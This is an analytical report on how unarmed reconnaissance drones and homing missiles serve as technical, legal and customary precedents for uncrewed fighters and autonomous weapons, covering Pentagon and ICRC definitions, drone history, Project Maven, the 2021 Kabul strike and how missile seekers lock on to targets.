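# Reconnaissance drones and homing missiles as precedents for autonomous weapons

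## How a targeting decision is divided between people and machines

For decades, armed forces have flown unarmed reconnaissance drones and fired homing missiles, which steer themselves to a target using an onboard sensor. Several air forces now want uncrewed fighters, which are jets that can carry and launch weapons in air combat with no one aboard. People cite both older systems as precedents when they argue about whether, and on what terms, to build these fighters. Some say uncrewed fighters continue a practice that states accepted long ago, some say they break with it, and others say drones and missiles had already loosened human control before anyone proposed an uncrewed fighter. These are all claims about which parts of an attack a machine performs, so discussing them requires names for those parts.

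In a hypothetical but ordinary engagement, a reconnaissance drone flies back and forth over a stretch of road that its crew has marked on a map. Its infrared camera picks up three warm shapes, and software draws a box around each on a distant screen. An analyst compares the boxed shapes with earlier reports and concludes that one is an enemy rocket launcher and the other two are lorries. The officer in charge chooses the launcher as the target, checks the rules of engagement and what else is on the road, and approves an attack. A crewed aircraft fires a missile. The missile's seeker, the sensor and processor that detect and follow a target, tracks the launcher and steers the missile into it, and a fuze sets off the warhead.

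That attack has seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it here |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A sensor sweeps an area where targets may be | The drone, on a route its crew set |
| Detection | Something stands out from the background as an object | The drone's camera and software |
| Identification | The object gets a label: launcher, lorry, decoy | The analyst |
| Choice of target | This object, and no other, becomes the thing to attack | The officer |
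| Authorisation | Someone with the authority to do so orders or permits the attack | The officer |
| Guidance | The weapon steers itself to the object | The seeker |
| Detonation | The warhead goes off | The fuze |

Choosing a target and authorising the attack can be divided between a person and a machine, although they are easy to confuse here because one person does both within a minute. An officer could authorise an attack on any launcher in the valley and let the weapon select one. Or software could recommend the launcher as the best target and the officer could merely agree.

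Military writers often call the whole sequence the "kill chain" and divide it into fewer stages. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, uses three: identifying, tracking and engaging. Its examples show why a finer division helps. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard software, and detonate on impact. Earlier that year Russia had deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack). Ukrainian intelligence reports that the V2U can go from perceiving a target to striking it with no operator involved, but this evidence comes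 from the opposing side. Both drones can correctly be called autonomous, but the word is not very informative unless the writer specifies the stage, because on these accounts a person chose the target in the first case and no person did in the second.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can begin an attack by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has to approve the attack and nobody can stop it.

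The same hardware can fit more than one of these descriptions. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius 600 and 700 drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the entire mission while someone supervises. But Just Security recounts a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The difference depends on how the user sets up and runs the drone, so inspecting the aircraft alone would not reveal it.

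The loop terms also cover only the authorisation stage. They don't specify who searched for the object, identified it or picked it out from nearby objects. An officer who spends a morning studying a vehicle before approving an attack and one who approves whatever the software marks are both in the loop.

### The Pentagon's definitions

Much of the vocabulary in the public debate comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, reviewed the revision clause by clause in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) and found the substance of the main definitions unchanged.

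The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". A weapon that an operator can override still meets this definition. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon systems, and they correspond roughly to a human on the loop.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". This class corresponds roughly to having a human in the loop. The weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end. Of the seven stages, search, detection, identification, guidance and detonation can all pass to the machine, but the operator must still choose which targets to engage.

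The directive has a separate clause for homing missiles within its semi-autonomous class. The clause covers fire-and-forget missiles, which need no further guidance from the operator after launch, and lock-on-after-launch missiles, whose seekers find an object only in flight. The area within which such a seeker can detect and lock on to objects when it switches on is called its acquisition basket. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected.

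This definition is odd because it classifies a missile partly by how people use it. The clause covers a missile fired at a lone warship in open water, with the seeker set to switch on close by. It no longer obviously applies if the crew fires the same missile toward a crowded strait without knowing what is there. The clause also requires only a high probability that the right target is in the basket. Views about precedent differ partly over whether a seeker that finds its object in flight has itself "selected" that object.

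The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", and Scharre reports that the phrase caused considerable confusion. The 2023 revision defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class or type of target does not qualify, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model has not selected a specific target group. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

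The definition states how specific a group of targets must be when it is selected, but not how long the selection lasts. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could now hunt for individual tanks in the area that seem to belong to the original formation, but it is unclear whether the officer's selection still covers them.

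### What the directive requires

The directive covers only armed systems, including homing missiles and uncrewed fighters. It does not cover unarmed reconnaissance drones, however much of the flying and searching they do by themselves. It also excludes mines and any munition that an operator steers by hand, by laser or through a wire.

The main requirement for autonomous weapons is a senior review, held once before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area consistent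 with its commander's intentions and, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further input. The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre takes it to mean that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and geography. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

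- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which takes in most homing missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

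The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023, and Scharre points out that it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need if any one of the approving officials requests it.

Every weapon in either class must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have relied on that phrase for years in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and the department kept it unchanged in 2023. The phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Just Security describes "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners prefer, as equally ambiguous.

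The directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in the text, and appropriate judgment is a different standard, because an officer can exercise judgment when deciding to activate a weapon that will then choose its own targets. The directive does not ban such weapons, even for attack, but refers them to three officials, who may approve them.

### The review of 2026

The Pentagon may soon change Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days to issue an update, with a further review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. That made the deadline 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, and no report of a new version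 had appeared by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version.

The memorandum gives some hints about the direction of the updated directive, which must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Military AI in general must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum's glossary defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This describes a person on the loop, and the memorandum does not call for a person to approve each attack.

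A revision of US targeting doctrine also anticipates a larger role for AI. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described it in June. The document presents current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement may well be accurate about current practice, but as a rule it would be stricter than anything in the directive.

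The definition of "fully autonomous weapons" also matters outside the Pentagon, because it determines what a promise about them covers. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

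### The Red Cross definition

In a position published in May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as a radar emission or a heat source. According to the ICRC, the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

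The ICRC's definition is close to the Pentagon's, and both depend on the verb "select". But the ICRC has no semi-autonomous class for borderline cases, and its test is what the user knows about the coming strike. The Pentagon's clause on homing missiles instead considers what target the operator selected and how likely the crew's procedures are to bring the missile to it. A missile that locks on after launch can satisfy that clause even if its user has only a general idea of what it will hit, so the ICRC's definition may count it as autonomous when the Pentagon's does not. The ICRC's wording also seems to cover landmines, which the Pentagon's directive excludes by name.

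### Technical, legal and customary precedent

People who call the homing missile or the reconnaissance drone a precedent may mean it in a technical sense, that the machine worked. The evidence for this comes from trials and combat records, and it covers only the stages of a targeting decision that the machine performed and the conditions it operated in. If a drone reliably finds vehicles on a desert road, that is weak evidence that a machine could find them in a city, and no evidence that it could choose which one to attack, since the drone never made that choice.

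Legal precedent depends on what states have accepted. They can show acceptance through a treaty that regulates a weapon without banning it, national reviews that find a weapon lawful, or a general practice that they regard as lawful. Practice is the hardest to interpret. A government that never protested against homing missiles may have considered them lawful, or may never have considered the question. It may also have accepted them only as crews then used them, against a ship or aircraft that a person had already selected.

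A practice becomes a customary precedent through habit. Officers train with a weapon, ministries buy its successor, and after a while hardly anyone asks whether a machine should be doing that part of the work. Habit can explain why a practice goes unchallenged, but a separate argument is needed to show that the practice is good or lawful. Customary international law binds states, so this report groups it with legal precedent.

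From the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to a Just Security article. It is a strong technical precedent for handing every stage from search to detonation to a machine, at least where the target is a radar that reveals its position by transmitting. It does not show that other states agreed to weapons that choose their own targets. It is also a weak customary precedent if, as the same article remarks, the capacity is older than many people realise, because a practice can hardly come to seem normal to people who have not noticed it.

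## Uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft: automated flight, human targeting

A reconnaissance drone has to get a camera to the right place, and then someone has to make sense of the pictures. Engineers began automating the flying in the early 1960s and had largely succeeded by the end of the century. People interpreted the pictures throughout that period, and software has since taken over only part of that work.

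### The Lightning Bug over Vietnam

The first drone with a substantial combat record began as a target for gunnery practice. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane with a missile and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. The United States wanted to photograph defended territory without risking another prisoner. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) reports that Ryan Aeronautical received just over $1 million in February 1962 to turn four of its Firebee target drones into reconnaissance aircraft, and that the system was ready 91 days later. Its descendants, known as Lightning Bugs, first flew over China in August 1964 and moved to Vietnam that October.

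A transport aircraft carried the drone under its wing and released it in the air. The drone then followed a route that its crew had programmed, using its own navigation instruments, while operators on the transport monitored it. It photographed the ground on film, flew to a recovery area and opened a parachute. In later years, a helicopter caught it on the way down. A courier jet took the film away for developing before an analyst could see what the drone had passed over. Useful intelligence took days to arrive, and each mission directly involved almost 30 people.

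The drone often failed to pass over the right place. Its navigation system drifted by about 3% of the distance travelled, so after a 200-mile approach it had an even chance of straying six to nine miles from its planned track during the photographic run. The error mattered little at 50,000 feet, but after 1967 most missions flew low, where the camera had to pass within a mile of its subject, and often closer. Before the ceasefire of 1973 the drones reached fewer than half of their planned reconnaissance targets, mainly because of navigation errors. One of the air force's remedies, from June 1972, was to put a television camera in the nose of some drones so that an officer on the launch aircraft could steer by the picture.

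The drones were most useful when crewed aircraft could not do the job. In December 1972, when monsoon cloud covered Hanoi during an American bombing campaign, drones flew 77 sorties at the peak of the attack, while crewed RF-4C reconnaissance jets flew 12. But drones flew only 12% of American reconnaissance sorties that year, and Ehrhard warns against overrating them.

Losses were high by the standards of crewed aviation. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Ryan AQM-34N* reports that one high-altitude version flew 138 preprogrammed missions between 1967 and 1971, and that crews recovered almost 65% of the aircraft. No air force would have accepted such losses with pilots aboard, so the record shows only that automated flight was good enough for an aircraft its owners were willing to lose.

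Lockheed's D-21, a more ambitious drone of the same period, had fully autonomous flight controls and cruised at more than three times the speed of sound. On its first operational mission, in November 1969, its guidance failed, and it crossed China and kept flying until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. Because the drone was unarmed, the error resulted only in the loss of the aircraft and some secret technology.

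### Live video in the Bekaa Valley

Israel's drones of 1982 were slower and smaller than the Lightning Bug, but they sent back video in flight. This made them useful during an attack, when film would have arrived too late.

In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon, and its air force wanted to destroy the Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) draws on interviews with David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force and ran the operation from Tel Aviv. The original plan covered 14 batteries, but drones then spotted five more moving from the Golan Heights. Ivry revised the plan the next morning, 9 June, and kept at least two drones in the air to follow the mobile launchers.

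The attack began at 2 p.m. Israel first sent in drones as bait, so that Syrian crews would switch on their radars and give away their positions. Crewed F-4 jets then fired missiles that home on radar signals. Within two hours Israel had destroyed all 19 batteries without losing an aircraft. Ehrhard traces this use of drones to the 1973 war, when Israel used American-made target drones to imitate an attacking formation.

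The drones provoked the radars and showed Ivry where the batteries were, but he decided which to attack and when. Live video also let the air force hold back. Two weeks later, Israeli drones followed another group of launchers that kept hiding in villages. According to Ivry, who commanded the attack, the air force waited to strike until the launchers had moved somewhere less populated. Nobody could have made such a decision from film developed days later.

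### Predator and Global Hawk

The American Predator was in some ways less automated than the Lightning Bug. A pilot in a ground station flew it with a stick and throttle while a second operator worked the camera, both over a satellite link. The US Air Force began flying Predators over the Balkans in the mid-1990s. By the Kosovo war of 1999, they were sending targeting information in real time to an air operations centre, where staff relayed it to the strike aircraft.

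Remote piloting solved the Lightning Bug's worst problem, since a pilot who can see the ground can correct the course. Satellite navigation also solved it, by giving the aircraft its position, and this made long automated flights practical. Some of the flight software was already mature. Boeing's experimental Condor, which flew in the late 1980s, could take off, fly between stored waypoints and land by itself, and it once stayed up for 60 hours. According to Ehrhard, when a mechanical fault pushed its rudder to one side on a test flight, the software adjusted the other control surfaces and landed the aircraft safely.

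Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone that first flew in 1998, brought that kind of automation into service. Its crew loads a mission plan, and the aircraft flies it from take-off to landing. A pilot on the ground supervises and can redirect the aircraft with a keyboard and mouse, but has no control stick. If the control link fails, the aircraft follows instructions planners wrote beforehand. Analysts on the ground interpret the images.

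Automated flight transferred only part of the job to machines. Flying supports the search but is not one of the seven stages of an attack, and a drone can fly itself for a day and a half without identifying a single object. The larger change between 1964 and 1999 was in the link between camera and viewer. It cut the delay from days to seconds, so people could use the pictures to direct an attack while it was happening.

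### Arming the Predator

Until 2001, a Predator crew who found a target had to call in another aircraft to attack it. That February, the US Air Force test-fired a Hellfire, a small laser-guided missile designed for helicopters, from a Predator in flight. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October. The same crew could then watch a person or vehicle and fire at it, so the Predator was no longer purely a reconnaissance drone.

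Arms control had been one of the obstacles to arming drones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 310 to 3,410 miles, and its definition covered any uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that used wings for most of its flight and delivered a weapon. Ehrhard cites a retired general, Gordon Fornell, who studied the treaty for the air force and concluded that arming one drone could lead to restrictions on every drone of its type, or even a ban. Before the Hellfire tests, government lawyers decided that the treaty allowed an armed Predator. Armed drones became normal after one government's lawyers had interpreted a treaty written with cruise missiles in mind. Their interpretation is some legal precedent for arming an uncrewed aircraft, but it is not an agreement among states that such aircraft are acceptable.

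Arming the drones changed who fired and how quickly, but it gave the aircraft no decisions to make. The crew aimed the camera, and the missile flew to a laser spot that someone held on the target. People in other countries could watch the same video and advise on the strike or authorise it. The crew no longer had to hand the target over to a second aircraft, so a second crew no longer had the chance to see something the first had missed.

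### Project Maven and its successor

By the mid-2010s American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memorandum that set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. The team's work, which became known as Project Maven, began with automating part of the viewing of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. People labelled objects in existing footage, and engineers used the labelled images to train software to find similar objects in new footage. The software drew a box around each object and labelled it, for example as a type of vehicle. An analyst then judged whether the label was right and whether the object mattered.

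Armed forces have worked on automatic target recognition since the 1970s, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The study found that performance still fell rapidly in cluttered scenes or worsening weather, and that the use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the study is a poor guide to current accuracy. But the effect of clutter and weather is still a reason to ask how any reported accuracy figure was obtained.

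The software company Palantir builds Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, which is a targeting system as well as a video tool. The system places detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map, where staff can examine an object, nominate it as a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and send the proposal for approval. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version for its military command.

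Officially, people still confirm what an object is, choose it as a target and approve the attack. Even if practice matches the Pentagon's assurances to Bloomberg, the software can influence those decisions considerably. If it marks 12 vehicles and misses a thirteenth, the officer chooses from 12. An analyst who once had to scan a whole road may now look mainly at what the software has marked.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

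People can also misread video when they analyse it without software. In August 2021 American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport after the Taliban had taken the city. On 26 August ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked one of the airport gates and killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later the US military fired a Hellfire missile from a drone at a car in Kabul, believing the car was carrying a bomb to the airport, and killed ten civilians.

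General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, explained on 17 September how his staff came to follow the car (transcript in CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, they had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory. The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The staff also believed that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and that morning they had up to six MQ-9 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, watching it.

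At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there. Its driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker. The strike cell, a team in Qatar whose job was to disrupt attacks on the evacuation, wrongly identified him as a threat, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. McKenzie said, "We selected this car based on its movement at a targeted area of interest". The drones followed the car around the city for the next eight hours.

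| Local time | What the drones' cameras showed | What the watchers inferred | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla stops at the compound, where its occupants collect a bag | The car in the warnings has visited an ISIS-K site | The car probably had no connection with ISIS-K |
| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | An apparent match for a new report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | The compound housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation |
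| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot of the car | They are loading explosives | *New York Times* reporters found that the men had loaded containers of water |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walks up to it | He is a fellow conspirator | It is unlikely that anyone killed had a link to ISIS-K |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits, followed by a large fireball | There were explosives in the car | The most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car |

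McKenzie said that leaders on the ground and members of the strike cell made the decision to fire. He said they had reached "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat and struck in self-defence under the existing rules of engagement. He took full responsibility as the commander of US forces in the region. The team had tried to limit the harm by waiting until the car was parked and setting the missile to detonate inside it. They reported two adult men at the scene.

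In fact there were children in the courtyard. CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children aged 10, 16 and 20, a cousin aged 30, and five other children aged between two and seven.

The military took nearly three weeks to admit the mistake publicly. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Officials involved in the strike had already assessed that civilians had probably died, according to Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The evidence comes from 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which the military released after the *New York Times* sued for them, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

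Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second review from outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led it, and his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (Axios, 2021) quotes Said as blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the staff had decided that the Corolla was the one in the warnings, they mistook a jug a man was carrying for a bomb.

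Said's team also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, CBS News reported in *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Nobody noticed the child at the time. In remarks to reporters carried by Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said partly defended the people who missed these signs, saying that they had hours to absorb the material and decide, while he had weeks to study it.

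He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The military later decided not to hold anyone accountable. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that press investigations gave compelling evidence that the military had not taken all feasible precautions, and that the Pentagon had published only a fact sheet. The full review was classified, so outsiders cannot easily check its legal conclusion.

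According to the official account, people made every important judgement. They chose the compound to watch, picked out the car, interpreted the jugs and approved the shot. The drones kept the car in view all day, and the missile hit the intended car. The later stages could not correct the identification error because everyone involved was mistaken about who the driver was. Human approval therefore does not guarantee that the target has been correctly identified.

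A machine would not necessarily have done better. Detection software might have marked the child in those last two minutes, and someone might then have stopped the strike. But the mistake was about what the men intended, and correct labels such as "vehicle", "man" and "container" would not have settled that. A single strike also cannot show how often crews make such errors.

### What the reconnaissance record is a precedent for

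Uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft set their strongest precedent in automated flight. Condor and Global Hawk show that software can fly a large aircraft for many hours and cope with some faults, but both flew steadily at high altitude. The Lightning Bug is a better comparison for flight through defended airspace, and it often missed its reconnaissance targets. None of these aircraft had to outmanoeuvre an opponent, as an uncrewed fighter might.

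The record is also a customary precedent for fighting at a distance, at least within the US military. When reporters asked McKenzie whether the Kabul strike cast doubt on future strikes in a country where the United States had no troops, he rejected the comparison. He expected such strikes to go ahead, with more time to study the target and probably under a stricter standard.

The early flights are much weaker legal precedent. The drones over China carried Nationalist Chinese markings, and when Beijing announced in November 1964 that it had shot one down, American officials claimed to be "baffled". The incident caused little controversy, which Ehrhard takes as a sign that a lost drone was politically safer than a captured pilot. The lack of controversy hardly shows that states accepted the flights as lawful, because the United States would not admit to them.

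Machine-aided detection is the newest part of the record and the closest to a targeting decision. Maven is evidence that armed forces find such software useful enough to buy on a large scale, but most public information about its performance comes from the people who run or sell it. States have also discussed machine-aided detection less than weapons. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen urged the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations to consider intelligence processing as well as targeting.

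None of these aircraft is a precedent for a machine that chooses its own target. The Lightning Bug could not interpret its own photographs, and the armed Predator fired at targets its crew had picked. The homing missile is a better example of an accepted weapon that finds its own target, because its seeker may not detect the object it hits until after the crew has fired.

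## Homing missiles: what the weapon decides after launch

A homing missile steers by what its own sensor detects, so it can hit a target that moves after the crew fires. Earlier weapons mostly missed. Robert Work, who set up Project Maven, reports in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War exploded more than 3,300 feet from their aim points, so commanders sent as many as 1,000 bombers against one target. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. Work argues that this accuracy spares civilians because a force can do the same damage with fewer and smaller warheads.

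Every homing missile guides itself toward its target. Some also search an area, detect the objects in it and home in on one of them, so nobody knows at launch exactly which object they will hit. Whether a missile does this depends mainly on when its seeker locks on.

### How a seeker works

A seeker detects energy coming from an object, compares the reading with a target profile and steers the missile to keep the object in view. An early acoustic torpedo had microphones on either side of its body. If propeller noise was louder on the left, the rudder turned the torpedo left until the noise was equal on both sides. A missile chasing an aircraft has to aim ahead of it. It turns until the direction to the aircraft stops changing while the distance shrinks, which is also how a sailor recognises that another ship is on a collision course.

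| Energy | Example | What fits the profile | What else may fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Acoustic torpedo | Propeller noise | A noisemaker towed behind a ship |
| Heat | Sidewinder air-to-air missile | A hot spot against a cold sky | A flare, or the sun |
| Radar reflections | Harpoon anti-ship missile | A strong echo from the sea surface | Another ship, or a cloud of metal strips |
| Radar emissions | Missiles fired at the Syrian batteries in 1982 | A transmission of a known kind | A decoy transmitter |
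| Image | Norway's Naval Strike Missile | An outline like one in a stored library | A ship of similar shape |

A passive seeker only receives energy, such as heat or sound, while an active seeker sends out its own signal, usually radar, and detects the echo. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that active seekers are more accurate but easier for an enemy to detect, and that they tend to be heavier and shorter-ranged. In semi-active homing, a radar or laser outside the missile illuminates the target, and the missile follows the reflection. The operator must usually keep the beam on the target until impact, and can still make the missile miss by moving the beam away.

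In principle, the seeker simply checks whether a reading matches the stored profile, and the missile cannot learn a new pattern after launch. Recognition software typically identifies tanks by their shape and height, and submarines by their sound. The seeker does not use anything outside the profile, including most legally relevant facts. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not detect civilians near a target, and that almost none could recognise a surrender.

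A match therefore identifies a target much less fully than an analyst does. It establishes that something is hot, loud or ship-shaped, and people have to establish the rest before they fire. In July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* suggests that the crew may have misread the launcher's radar and mistaken the airliner for a military transport. If that account is right, the crew chose the wrong aircraft and the missile followed it. The Buk's homing system was good at finding aircraft but much worse at telling a large transport from an airliner.

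### Locking on before and after launch

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already following a particular object when the crew fires. A fighter pilot with an early Sidewinder turned towards an enemy aircraft, which the pilot could normally see, and listened for a tone in the headset that meant the seeker had picked up a heat source. After launch, the missile only had to keep following that object, although it might switch to a flare or a hotter aircraft nearby.

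With lock-on after launch, the crew gives the missile the target's expected location. The missile flies there by inertial navigation, estimating its position from its own movements, then switches on its seeker and scans the area. Crews use this method when the target is too far away for the seeker to detect at launch. It also suits stealth aircraft, which carry missiles inside the fuselage, where the airframe blocks the seeker's view.

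A Sidewinder pilot selects a target by pointing at it. The crew of a long-range anti-ship missile instead describes the target, such as a large ship near a given position at a given time, and the seeker selects an object that fits. If only the intended ship fits the description, both methods select the same target. But the description can also fit the wrong object, or several objects, and the crew may have no way of knowing.

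Some missiles can be corrected in flight. The AIM-120 AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, can receive updates about its target from the launching aircraft before its own radar takes over. Lipton (2023) reports in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* that crews generally cannot recall homing munitions, and cites Paul Scharre's comparison of them to a police dog sent after a suspect. Scharre describes their autonomy as "limited" because they mainly refine their own path. But Boulanin and Verbruggen note that many can still take instructions over a data link. A link costs money, the enemy can jam it, and it helps only if someone has new information to send.

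### Homing weapons since 1943

Homing weapons date from about the 1940s. Just Security dates homing torpedoes to the Second World War, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the ancestry of precision weapons to experiments of the 1930s and 1940s. Popular Science repeats a statement by the news site Defense One that homing missiles were "first developed in the 1960s", which is too late even for missiles in the narrow sense.

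The German navy began using acoustic torpedoes, among the first homing weapons, in 1943. Its T5, which U-boats fired at convoy escorts from that September, homed on the noise of fast propellers. The seeker followed any sound that fit this profile, whether it came from a British propeller or a German one, so U-boat crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. Within months, the Allies were towing noisemakers behind their ships to draw the torpedo away.

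The American counterpart was a torpedo, the Mk 24 "Fido", which Work dates to May 1943 and describes as the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind. An aircraft dropped it near a submarine, typically one that had just dived, and the torpedo used underwater microphones around its middle to find and follow the boat. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar, against ships. The heat-seeking Sidewinder missile was first used in combat in 1958. The Harpoon anti-ship missile followed in the late 1970s and AMRAAM in 1991, both with radar seekers that can find their targets well after launch.

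Seekers that pick up a target out of the operator's sight are about as old as homing itself. Fido had to find its submarine after it entered the water, whereas the Sidewinder, which came 15 years later, locked on while still attached to the aircraft. The technical precedent is therefore long, and the customary one arguably is too, since navies kept buying weapons like Fido.

These weapons are a narrower precedent than their age suggests, because they were used in places where a mistaken attack was unlikely. In 1943, a loud propeller in the right place a few hundred feet under the Atlantic almost certainly belonged to a submarine, and the aircrew had often just watched it dive. Work makes a similar argument about CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979 that could wait unattended on a deep-sea mooring and released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. He rates the risk of a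 mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. This safety came largely from the surroundings, so a weapon that searched a harbour with the same sonar would not be as safe.

On land there is usually more to confuse a seeker. One American solution was to deliver many small sensors to a place where a person had already found a group of vehicles. The CBU-105, a bomb the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small munitions over an area of roughly 1,500 by 500 feet. Each uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. In Work's classification, this weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles, even though no one assigns individual munitions to individual vehicles.

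### What else is in the acquisition basket

How well the crew's description singles out one object depends on the size of the area the seeker must search and what else is in it. An invented but realistic example shows the rough numbers.

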